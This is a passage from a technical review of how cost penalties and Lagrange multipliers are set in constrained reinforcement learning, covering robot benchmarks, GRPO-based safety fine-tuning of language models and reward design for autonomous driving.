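| Goal, 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 / 429 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
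| Ant, 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |

No method was consistently best. Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the gradient update kept the average cost within the limit 12 times, and the fixed weight and PID control did so nine times each. Among the methods within the limit, the gradient update had the highest return seven times, PID control six times and the fixed weight twice. All three exceeded the limit of 25 on Goal. These counts are crude, since at a limit of 25 a cost of 25.5 counts as a failure and a cost of 24.9 as a success. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between seeds.

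The fixed weight's poor performance is surprising, because Spoor and colleagues chose it from their own sweep to match the limit. On Circle, a weight meant to give a cost of 25 gave 4.8. On the four velocity tasks, with the same limit, the costs were between 0.5 and 6.3. Spoor and colleagues discuss a smaller shortfall on Button, where the cost was 14.1, and attribute it to smoothing.

Smoothing could also account for the larger misses if behaviour jumps at a threshold, though this is an inference from the published averages, not a finding of the study. Suppose every run ends with a cost of 50 just below some weight and 0 just above it. A smoothed curve would still pass through 25, so a designer who used it to pick a weight for a cost of 25 would get a cost of 50 or 0 instead.

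The spread between seeds fits this account. On HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the fixed weight gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Three runs with a cost of about 940 and seven with a cost near zero would give almost the same figures. If those three runs earned returns of about 7,100 and the other seven about 2,800, the average return would be 4,090 with a standard deviation of 1,970, close to the reported 4,089 and 1,972. Other splits could also fit, and the curves for individual runs are available only on request.

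Cost varied less between runs with adaptive weights. At a limit of 400, the standard deviation of cost on the four velocity tasks was 199 to 428 with fixed weights, 35 to 191 with the gradient update, and 25 to 132 with PID control. An algorithm that adjusts λ in response to the measured cost can keep a run near the limit even where a small change in a fixed λ would make the cost very high or very low.

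### How much depends on the settings

On Goal, PID control ended with a cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10, probably because its gains were too small. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of gains, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. The gradient update used a step size 350 times as large as K_I. To meet the limit, λ has to rise from its starting value of 1 to about 4.7, and with this K_I the net excess cost must add up to about 37,000 units to raise it that far. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run contains 1,750 updates, so the cost would have to exceed the limit by an average of 21 units throughout training. It was still 17 units over at the end, which suggests that λ was still rising.

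Belouadah and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking. They trained both adaptive methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds each. PID control matched or beat the gradient update's return on all five velocity tasks, most clearly on Hopper, where its return was 1,579 against 607. It did far worse than the gradient update on the four navigation tasks, with a return of 6.4 against 21.8 for the Point robot on the goal task.

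In the tests by Spoor and colleagues, PID control earned a reward of 24.7 on a goal task with the same kind of robot and the same limit, but it exceeded that limit by about 6 units. The gradient update earned 1,683 on Hopper in their study, almost three times as much as in the later one. Differences this large between two implementations of one method make it hard to say which update rule is better in general.

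### What λ means when the gradients are rescaled

The weights that Spoor and colleagues report are not values of λ in J_R − λJ_C. They use the rescaling that Stooke and colleagues introduced, which brings the reward and cost parts of each update to the same size. If ∇J_R and ∇J_C are the directions in parameter space that raise return and cost fastest, each update moves the policy along

(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = |∇J_R| / |∇J_C|

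Dividing by 1 − u shows that the actual weight on cost is λβ. If the reward gradient is 50 times as long as the cost gradient, λ = 1 has the same effect as an ordinary weight of 50. Because β changes during training, the actual weight on cost in this study changes even when λ is fixed. The rescaling makes λ easier to compare across tasks with rewards of different sizes, but a designer cannot reuse Walker2d's λ of 1.19 in a program that lacks the rescaling.

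With exact gradients, the update rule would produce only two kinds of agent across the whole sweep, apart from those trained at exactly λ = 1. The paper does not discuss this. On the trade-off frontier, the return and cost gradients point in the same direction, because any small change that raises return also raises cost, and the rescaling makes them equally long. At λ = 1 they therefore cancel at every point on the frontier, so the policy could stop anywhere on it. Below 1 the policy would keep moving towards the highest return, and above 1 towards the lowest cost.

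Gradient estimates are noisy in practice. When noise makes up most of their measured length, β stays roughly constant and the rule behaves more like an ordinary weighted sum. This is presumably why the measured frontiers have intermediate points. Even so, the matching weights for the velocity tasks are all above 1 at a limit of 25 and all below 1 at a limit of 400. Some of the sensitivity that Spoor and colleagues report near λ = 1 may therefore come from the rescaling rather than the tasks.

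### Hopper's second steep stretch

Hopper's measured frontier cannot be the true one, because its slope increases again above a cost of about 300. When an agent may use any randomized policy, the best return is a concave function of cost, so the true frontier's slope cannot increase as cost rises.

The averages in the comparison above show how much return is missing. Hopper earned 1,683 at a cost of 24.5 with the gradient update, and 1,980 at a cost of 429 with a fixed weight. Suppose an operator runs an agent from the first group on 20% of episodes and one from the second on the other 80%. The average cost is about 348 and the average return about 1,920. PID control had the same cost and earned only 1,713. (The fixed-weight runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 623 in return, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

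One possible cause is smoothing, since averaging neighbouring weights and seeds can give the curve a shape that no set of policies would produce. Another is imperfect training. A fast gait may earn much more than a slow one but be hard to discover while the penalty discourages speed, so agents at intermediate weights may settle for a slow gait with occasional violations. The policy network may also contribute, because a single bell curve over motor commands cannot easily represent a random choice between two gaits.

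The agents also optimized discounted reward and cost, with a discount factor of 0.99, while the graphs show undiscounted totals, including the costs of several hundred. A policy on the frontier for the discounted quantities need not be on the frontier for the undiscounted ones. The published results don't show how much each of these causes contributes.

The frontiers still show what PPO achieves with a given amount of training, which may be what a practitioner choosing a limit wants to know. But a steep stretch may reflect a behaviour that is hard to learn, and not only a limit that requires giving up a lot of reward.

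### Side effects in SafeLife

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar sweep in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent moves around a grid of living patterns, and the cost is the damage it does to patterns unrelated to its task.

When the task was to remove certain patterns, penalty weights below about 0.35 hardly affected performance or safety. Above that value, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to almost zero as the agent gave up on the reward. This flat stretch followed by a jump resembles what the theory predicts. But performance fell before safety improved, and agents trained at weights in between had both a lower return and a higher cost than agents trained at lower weights. They cannot be optimal, because the lower-weight agents would score higher at any weight, so the dip must come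 from training.

When the task was to create patterns, agents could achieve a moderately high reward or few side effects, but not both. The combined evaluation score gave 75 points for full reward and up to 25 for speed, and subtracted 200 times the side effects. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, so an agent that did nothing would have scored higher.

The third task was to reach an exit, and the sweep varied the discount factor γ as well as the penalty. Raising γ made little difference, though it might have helped agents find distant exits. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but these remained substantial. The levels contained fragile green patterns, which a passing agent usually destroys, and robust yellow ones, which soon recover. The agents did not reliably learn to walk through the yellow patterns and avoid the green ones at any setting, and a larger penalty doesn't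 help an agent that hasn't learned which actions cause damage.

### Penalizing only the runs that exceed the limit

An agent can be much less sensitive to the weight λ if the penalty applies only above the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state, so the agent can act on how much of its allowance it has used. The agent loses λ times a run's entire cost if that cost exceeds the limit, and nothing otherwise. With a limit of 2 and λ = 5, a run with a cost of 1.9 has no penalty, while one with a cost of 2.1 has a penalty of 10.5.

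The experiment used a grid of 64 cells, where an agent earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Crossing a pit adds a cost of between 1 and 1.5, and the short route to the goal passes through several pits. With cost weights of 1, 5 and 10, the agent earned high rewards and met the cost limit of 2. A weight of 0.001 gave nearly the same results as no penalty.

In Ant-Circle, robots that had incurred high hazard costs earned little reward once the weight was raised fivefold, while on this grid a tenfold increase did little harm. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the form of the penalty may explain the difference. Once λ is large enough to deter runs over the limit, raising it further does not increase the penalty for runs within it. Jiang and colleagues prove that every sufficiently large λ keeps the expected cost within the limit.

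The algorithm in this test, a version of soft actor-critic, had another protection besides the penalty. It estimates future cost and picks actions whose estimated cost is within the limit. The paper acknowledges that a designer still has to find a suitable range of weights for each new environment.

### The starting value of an adaptive weight

An adaptive method requires choosing a starting value for λ instead of a fixed one. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues compared their method with dual ascent and found that the starting value mattered. Starting from 1,000 kept simple simulated robots within the cost limit but could substantially reduce their return. A high starting value would not necessarily have prevented accidents later in training, either. In Ant-Circle, the cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, around the 350th update, and then rose faster than λ could increase.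 By then, a λ that started high might already have fallen.

Starting values for the cost weight λ vary widely. Spoor and colleagues start at 1, while *RECREG* (2026) starts its PPO-Lagrangian baseline at 10 or 100, caps λ at 100 and updates it with a learning rate of 0.01. With plain gradient steps and a cost that stays 1 unit below the limit, λ would need 9,900 updates to fall from 100 to 1.

In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) tried several starting values for a PID-controlled cost weight and found that the choice changed the trade-off between return and safety. They measured safety as the average cost per step over all of training. This average includes every accident before the final policy was reached, so the starting value would affect it even if all the runs ended with the same policy.

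*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a study of automated driving, reports that PPO-Lagrangian is highly sensitive to the starting value of λ. It attributes the method's instability to violations that make λ grow quickly, which enlarges the policy updates. But it used a single random seed for all training, so chance could account for some of the differences. Belouadah and colleagues say that their method is less sensitive than others to the starting value and learning rate of λ. In all three cases, the researchers were presenting an alternative to the standard methods, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in them.

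### Adjusting the weight after training

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, also compared fixed and adaptive weights. They apply the weight λ when a trained policy acts, whereas the other experiments use it during training to change what the policy learns. Their agent is a neural network whose parameters do not change after training. It adapts to a new task by reading the record of its earlier attempts. To make it safer, they multiply the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the predicted cost of the next step, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the formula for an agent that stays close to a reference policy, with α = 1 and the one-step cost in place of long-run values.

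The adaptive version starts each new task at λ = 0. It raises λ after an episode that exceeds the cost budget and lowers it after one that stays below. For the fixed version, they tested weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on the training tasks and chose the one with the fewest episodes over budget among those that did not clearly reduce the return. On CarGoal no weight met this condition, so they used the one that came closest. The table gives the results on new tasks, with the fixed weight first in each pair:

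| Task | Fixed λ | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.3 | 0.831 / 0.832 | 3.47 / 3.45 | 19.0% / 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 1 | 0.150 / 0.164 | 10.17 / 9.69 | 13.7% / 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.3 | 0.484 / 0.461 | 13.29 / 11.80 | 18.7% / 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 220.8 / 218.5 | 3.94 / 3.59 | 18.0% / 15.8% |
| Ant | 10 | 274.4 / 286.4 | 3.49 / 4.08 | 17.4% / 18.4% |

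DarkRoom is a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a robot must navigate but cannot sense hazards until it touches them. The adaptive weight lowered the average cost on four tasks by 1% to 11%, but raised it by 17% on Ant. The share of episodes over budget never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points between the two versions.

Part of the improvement may come from a heavier penalty rather than from adaptation. On PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, the adaptive weight's average peak was higher than the fixed weight. Kwon and colleagues did not test a fixed weight equal to the adaptive weight's average, which would have separated the two effects.

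In their sweep of fixed weights, larger weights reduced the return on all five tasks, and on PointGoal and CarGoal they sometimes increased the share of episodes over budget. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a given history, a higher λ never raises the predicted cost of the next step. The cost of a whole episode can still rise, because a step that looks safe may lead to higher costs later.

### Varying λ and α together

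None of these experiments varied the cost weight and the entropy coefficient together. Spoor and colleagues set the entropy coefficient to zero throughout their main study, and *RECREG* did the same for its baseline. Jiang and colleagues used soft actor-critic but varied only the penalty.

Spoor and colleagues also ran a small test of soft actor-critic on Circle, with 15 cost weights and five seeds. Its frontier had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. But they kept the entropy weight α at 0.00001, which makes the entropy bonus almost negligible, so the difference probably comes from other features of the two algorithms.

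The closest evidence on how the penalty and the temperature interact comes from the cliff grid of Massiani and colleagues, where the penalty needed for safety grew with the temperature. That grid has only a handful of cells, and the experiments with simulated robots don't show how strong the interaction is when a neural network has to learn the policy.

In theory, a higher temperature α should make the jumps in cost gentler, and a designer who wants very few unsafe steps should need a larger weight. Testing this by repeating the 25-weight sweep on a single task at five temperatures, with ten seeds each, would take 1,250 runs. At about 23 core-hours per run, that is roughly half the computing time of the whole study by Spoor and colleagues. The test would also have to drop the gradient rescaling or extend it to the entropy term, because otherwise changing λ would also change the weight of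 entropy relative to reward.

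## Combining reward and cost when fine-tuning large models

In the sweep by Spoor and colleagues, rescaling the gradients changed how a given λ weighted cost against reward. A widely used method for fine-tuning large models has a similar side effect. It rescales scores within small groups of outputs, so the relative weight of reward and cost depends on whether they are combined before or after the rescaling.

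### From Safe RLHF to group scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model on the scores of a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people prefer. In 2023, Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF used separate models for helpfulness (the reward, r) and harmfulness (the cost, c). Safe RLHF then used PPO to maximize r − λc under a limit on expected cost, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes. The multiplier λ was adaptive, and the updates included a division by 1 + λ, like those of Stooke and colleagues.

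*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the reward and cost signals but replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also read images.

PPO also needs a critic, which for a large model is often another large network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, does without one. For each prompt, the program samples a group of G outputs and gives each a score S. It then computes each output's advantage:

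A = (S − mean of the group) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, with PPO's clipping rule to prevent large changes.

With a reward and a cost, a program can combine them first, by computing r − λc for each output and normalizing the result. Or it can normalize reward and cost separately and then subtract λ times the normalized cost. Suppose λ = 1 and a group contains four outputs:

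| Output | Reward | Cost | Combined first | Normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly success | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| Clean success | 1 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

When the program subtracts cost from reward before normalizing, the scores are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the costly success ties with the failures. When it normalizes them separately, the rewards become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the costs become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Subtracting these costs from the rewards puts the costly success below the failures.

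### What each order does to the cost weight

Let σ_r and σ_c be the standard deviations of reward and cost within the group, and r̄ and c̄ their means. The separately normalized advantage is

(r − r̄)/σ_r − λ(c − c̄)/σ_c = (1/σ_r)[(r − r̄) − λ(σ_r/σ_c)(c − c̄)]

The effective cost weight is therefore λσ_r/σ_c. In the example, σ_r is 0.5 and σ_c is 0.43, so a λ of 1 gives an effective weight of 1.15. The costly success would tie with the failures if λ were 0.87, but the value would be different for another prompt.

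Combining first keeps the ratio of cost to reward at λ within each group, but the denominator grows with λ:

σ_S = √(σ_r² − 2λCov(r,c) + λ²σ_c²)

When λ is large, σ_S is close to λσ_c, so λ nearly cancels and the advantage approaches the negative of the normalized cost. In the example:

| λ | Combined first: costly success, clean success, failure | Normalized separately: costly success, clean success, failure |
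|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 | −0.73, 1.58, −0.42 |
| 2 | −1.41, 1.41, 0.00 | −2.46, 2.15, 0.15 |
| 5 | −1.69, 0.91, 0.39 | −7.66, 3.89, 1.89 |
| 10 | −1.72, 0.74, 0.49 | −16.32, 6.77, 4.77 |

If the program combines reward and cost first, raising λ from 2 to 10 barely lowers the advantage of the costly success, which can never fall below −1.73. Most of the change is that the gap between clean successes and failures shrinks. Prompts on which every output is safe keep advantages of the same size at any λ, so raising λ cannot make prompts with hazards count for more in the batch.

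A small weight can also have a large effect. If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, only the cost varies, and dividing by σ_S cancels λ, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 100. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this problem in language model agents that rarely succeed, where a tiny extra reward term can supply most of the variation within a group.

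Whether the tie in the example is a mistake depends on what λ means. If one unit of cost really does cancel one unit of reward, a costly success is worth no more than a failure, and the tie is correct. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that combining the signals before normalizing gives any two outputs with the same weighted sum the same advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, regard such ties between different mixtures of rewards as lost information, so they proposed normalizing each signal separately. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, explain that combining first follows the weights on the raw rewards, while separate normalization divides each weight by that signal's standard deviation on the prompt.

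A designer who wants safety to take priority can instead build that priority into the method. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) normalizes each signal separately, then combines them so that an auxiliary reward can never make an output that does poorly on the primary objective rank above one that does well on it.

### Constrained GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines separate normalization with dual ascent. Each cost is 1 if an output breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the designer can limit the percentage of outputs that break it. The reward and cost weights add up to one.

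They also work out how the update responds to a small change in λ. With a single cost and a weight of 1 on the reward, combining first gives the update g = D/σ_S, where D = N_R − λN_C, and N_R and N_C are the group's estimates of the reward and cost gradients. Differentiating gives

dg/dλ = −N_C/σ_S + D Cov(S,c)/σ_S³

With separate normalization, the result is just −N_C/σ_c. Girgis and colleagues argue that the extra term makes one multiplier change the relative influence of the reward and the other constraints. Within a single group, this holds only for the standardized signals. The extra term points in the same direction as D, so it changes the length of the update but not the raw exchange rate. The update's direction can change when the program sums over many groups, because σ_S differs between them.

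The first test was a grid of 100 cells, a fifth of them lava, where an agent had to keep its battery charged and earned a reward only for reaching its goal. Lava and low battery each had a violation limit of 1%. Normalizing reward and cost separately let the violation rates rise towards these limits, and training varied less across five seeds. Combining reward and cost before normalizing pushed both rates close to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small.

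In a sweep of fixed weights, combining reward and cost before normalizing almost eliminated lava visits at the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, while normalizing them separately reduced visits gradually as the weight rose. The sharp drop probably comes from groups in which no run reaches the goal, because any positive weight on lava has its full effect in those groups.

The second test used a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to plan a car's path from camera images. The main objective covered progress and comfort, and three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the correct direction in 99% of cases. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and breaking a hard rule sets it to 0 for that scene. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car often starts in a poor position.

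| Training | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, combined first | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal fixed weights, normalized separately | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Hand-chosen fixed weights, combined first | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Hand-chosen fixed weights, normalized separately | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Adaptive weights, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
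| Adaptive weights, normalized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Separate normalization did better in every pair, but adapting the weights made a larger difference in stage 1. All four fixed-weight runs ended up worse than the model they started from, but they used only two sets of weights, so a proper search might have found better ones. PPO-Lagrangian, which trains a critic, did best in stage 2 and avoided collisions most often.

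No GRPO version reached 99% compliance on drivable area in these tests. Normalizing the scores separately gave 93% in stage 1, compared with 89% for combining them first. During training with the combined score, the multiplier for drivable area rose close to its maximum, yet compliance stayed below target and progress kept increasing. This could be the reverse of the lava problem. When every sampled path stays on the road, only the main reward varies, so normalizing the combined score restores that reward to full strength, however small its weight.

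The third test used school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalizes separately but has no limits. The table gives the share of correct answers by model size, in billions of parameters:

| Method | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
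| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

With the largest model, combining reward and cost before normalizing produced shorter answers than normalizing them separately (120 tokens against 257), but fewer correct ones. The limits required 75%, 90% and 95% correct answers for the three model sizes. Every method with limits met them on the training problems but missed them on the test problems. The tables for driving and mathematics don't show how much results varied between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

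### When the multiplier cancels completely

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tested the same choice on a model that answers questions about images. On harmful prompts, the base reward is 1 − p, where p is a scorer's probability that the answer gives harmful help. The cost is also p, so the combined score is 1 − (1 + λ)p. Dividing by the score's standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ, so the multiplier λ has no effect on the advantages for those prompts.

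Han trained with limits of 10% on harmful answers and 10% on refusals of harmless requests, then measured harmful answers on about 1,000 adversarial prompts. One alternative was to subtract the group mean but not divide by σ, which leaves the exchange rate at λ and lets the whole advantage grow with it. The figures are averages over three seeds:

| Advantage | No limits | Limits, raw scorer | Limits, corrected scorer |
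|---|---|---|---|
| Combined first, divided by σ | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| Combined first, not divided | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Normalized separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 with the usual division, but the model became no safer. Separate normalization gave the lowest rate of harm, but limits with a corrected scorer cut harm more without the division, by 7.0 points instead of 4.1.

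The corrected scorer mattered because dual ascent compares the average score with the limit. The raw scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, which raised the refusal multiplier to between 1.5 and 3.0 even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests. The high multiplier pushed the model away from refusing anything. Han adjusted the scores to match labelled examples, but kept the raw scores in the base reward, where only the ranking of answers matters.

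Han also compared adaptive and fixed weights in single runs with another scorer. The adaptive weight peaked at 2.0 and settled at 1.42, and harm ended at 7.6%. Harm was 8.1% with the weight fixed at 2 and 12.0% with it fixed at 1.42, compared with 12.2% without limits. Fixing the weight at the adaptive run's final value therefore barely reduced harm.

### A robot arm and a hybrid engine

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate normalization to a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Training happens in a video model that predicts what the camera would see, so collisions cause no physical damage. One network estimates task success from the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, with a limit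 of 0.2.

In simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, the trained arm succeeded without a collision in 53% of episodes, compared with 45% for the best earlier method. With obstacles along the path, an arrangement absent from training, the success rates were 49.6% and 49.5%. None of the component tests combined reward and cost before normalizing them, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the order of normalization.

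The starting multiplier strongly affected the results. On one task, the rate of safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value affected the early runs and the path training then took. The chosen model started at 0.2, and its cost was about 0.1 below the limit. That gap lowers the multiplier by 0.005 per update, so halving the multiplier from 0.2 takes 20 updates, which is as long as the shortest runs lasted.

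*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) applies penalties both before and after normalizing. It trains a small network, rather than a large model, to manage a hybrid vehicle's engine for 3,605 steps. The battery has to finish between 54.8% and 55.2% full. Before normalizing, the program subtracts an adaptive penalty for missing this range. After normalizing, it adds a bonus for runs that finish in range and subtracts further penalties from those that don't, so these later terms keep their size however large the first penalty becomes.

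They also change the denominator, dividing at each time step by the larger of σ and a floor proportional to the average size of the returns. The floor stops tiny differences from producing large advantages when all runs score nearly alike.

Over the last fifth of training, an average of 75% of runs across four seeds finished in range, compared with 27% for PPO-Lagrangian. In a single-seed sweep of the penalty weight, the share was 40% at a weight of 100, 80% at 350 and 49% at 1,000. Rownak and colleagues attribute the decline at high weights to noisier gradients. Terms added after normalization also need care, because training collapsed when the bonus for finishing in range was doubled to 1.0, about one standard deviation of the advantages.

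### Whether rare hazards weigh too much

Separate normalization gives more weight to a cost that varies less within a group. Suppose a group has 16 outputs and σ_r is 0.5. If eight outputs are unsafe, σ_c is also 0.5 and the effective weight is λ. If only one is unsafe, σ_c is 0.24 and the effective weight is about 2.1λ.

For costs that are either 0 or 1, the increase stops there. A hazard too rare to appear twice in one group gets the same effective weight however rare it is, and groups in which every output is safe contribute no cost signal. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures a signal's influence by the sum of its squared advantages over a batch, and shows that this sum is proportional to the share of groups in which the signal varies. With 16 outputs per group, that share is 81% for a hazard with a 10% chance per output and 1.6% for one with a 0.1%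 chance, so the rarer hazard has about a fiftieth of the influence by this measure.

Zheng and colleagues consider this too little for rare signals, so they multiply those signals' weights by the square root of the ratio between the shares. That would multiply the weight on the rarer hazard by about seven, up to a cap. In their tests, models learned a required output format in up to 26% fewer steps. But the signals in those tests measured format, length and correctness rather than hazards. A rare hazard may deserve less weight than a common one if it is no more harmful.

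Graded costs cause a more serious problem. Costs of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have the same normalized values as costs of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a harmless answer scored just 0.01 above the others is penalized as much as a clear violation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by σ magnifies noise in this way. Leaving out the division helped when rewards were noisy and made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise.

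Setting a floor on σ_c or computing the standard deviation over the whole batch would largely prevent this. *TRiMS* (2026) uses a batch-wide denominator because a single success in a group otherwise produces very large advantages and destabilizes training.

Olaleye and colleagues tested a method that removes the correlation between rewards before adding them, and found that it can train a model to lower one of them. With weights of 1 and 0.3, a correlation above 0.55 turns the smaller weight negative. In a mathematics test where the two rewards almost coincided, the one with the lower weight, for correct formatting, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. With two overlapping hazard detectors, this method could train the model to set off the one with the lower weight.

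### The KL penalty and the entropy bonus

GRPO usually subtracts a KL penalty, the generalization of the entropy bonus that keeps a policy near a reference model, with its own weight β. The program applies it after normalizing the scores, so β is in units of normalized advantage, not reward. For a single group, the equivalent temperature α in J_R − λJ_C + αH, with the KL penalty in place of entropy, is:

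| Method | Equivalent α | At β = 0.02, λ = 1 | At β = 0.02, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined first, divided by σ | βσ_S | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| Combined first, not divided | β | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Normalized separately | βσ_r | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Normalized separately, weights adding up to one | (1 + λ)βσ_r | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The figures use the four outputs from the first example. They change as the model learns, because the standard deviations change.

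Combining reward and cost first therefore raises the temperature, α, almost as fast as the cost weight, λ. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy divides an output's probability by exp(λ/α) for each unit of cost. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increases λ/α only from 115 to 123, while 1/α, the corresponding exponent for reward, falls from 115 to 12. The model avoids the hazard only slightly more than before but favors successful outputs much less. With weights that add up to one, as in Constrained GRPO, a higher λ also makes the KL penalty heavier relative to reward.

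Han measured how far models moved from the reference with β fixed at 0.02. In single runs with limits and the corrected scorer, combining first without the division by σ gave a KL divergence of 0.024 and 7.1% harm. Combining first with the division gave 0.037 and 10.6%, and separate normalization gave 0.048 and 5.0%. Part of the advantage of separate normalization over leaving out the division may come from a weaker KL penalty relative to the scores. But moving further from the reference does not in itself make a model safe, since combining first with the division moved the model further than leaving the division out and gave the most harm.

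There is little evidence on the effect of changing the KL and entropy terms directly. Girgis and colleagues also used a KL weight of 0.02 for driving, with an entropy bonus of 0.001 in the grid, and *SafeDojo* used no KL penalty. Rownak and colleagues found that raising the KL weight from 0.10 to 0.15 or 0.20 slowed learning without helping more runs finish in range. For the last fifth of training, they also replaced the entropy bonus on continuous actions with an entropy penalty, which raised the share of runs in range by four to five percentage points. This agrees with the earlier finding that entropy hurts tasks that need precise control, because the target range is narrow.

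Leaving out the division by σ may help preserve variety in a language model's outputs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that doing so made outputs both more diverse and better when the reward came from a noisy preference model.

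## What hand-chosen weights imply about accepted accidents

Autonomous-driving researchers usually choose reward weights by hand, and those weights determine how often a car can crash before driving scores worse than staying parked. Suppose a car earns g per kilometre, loses P per collision, and earns nothing while parked. If it averages D kilometres between collisions, its average net reward over that distance is gD − P, so driving beats staying parked when D is greater than P/g. If the cost signal counts collisions, P is the cost weight λ.

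With g = 1 and P = 100, the break-even distance is 100 km per collision. A car that drives 15,000 km a year could crash 150 times in that year and score the same as a car that never drove. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in the harder conditions of San Francisco. Raising the break-even distance to even the San Francisco figure would take a penalty of 24,800.

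### The audit of published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied a version of this test to published research. They gathered 19 papers, including every one on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue, and arbitrarily chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so they wrote to the papers' authors for missing details. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten, but not for the other, in which collisions appeared to be impossible.

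For each reward they estimated the undiscounted return G of three trips: staying parked, crashing halfway to the destination, and arriving safely. The indifference point is the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = pG(safe) + (1 − p)G(crash)

For every crash, the car then completes p/(1 − p) safe trips and half of another. If a trip is L km long, it covers

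L × [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] km per collision

If a parked car scores 0, a safe trip of length L scores gL, and a crash halfway through scores gL/2 − P, then driving and staying parked have equal expected scores when the car averages exactly one crash per P/g of travel. If P/g is less than L/2, even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked, so no crash rate makes the two equal.

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe arrival | Km per collision at indifference |
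|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, original CARLA reward | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none, crash beats parking |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 | none, crash beats parking |
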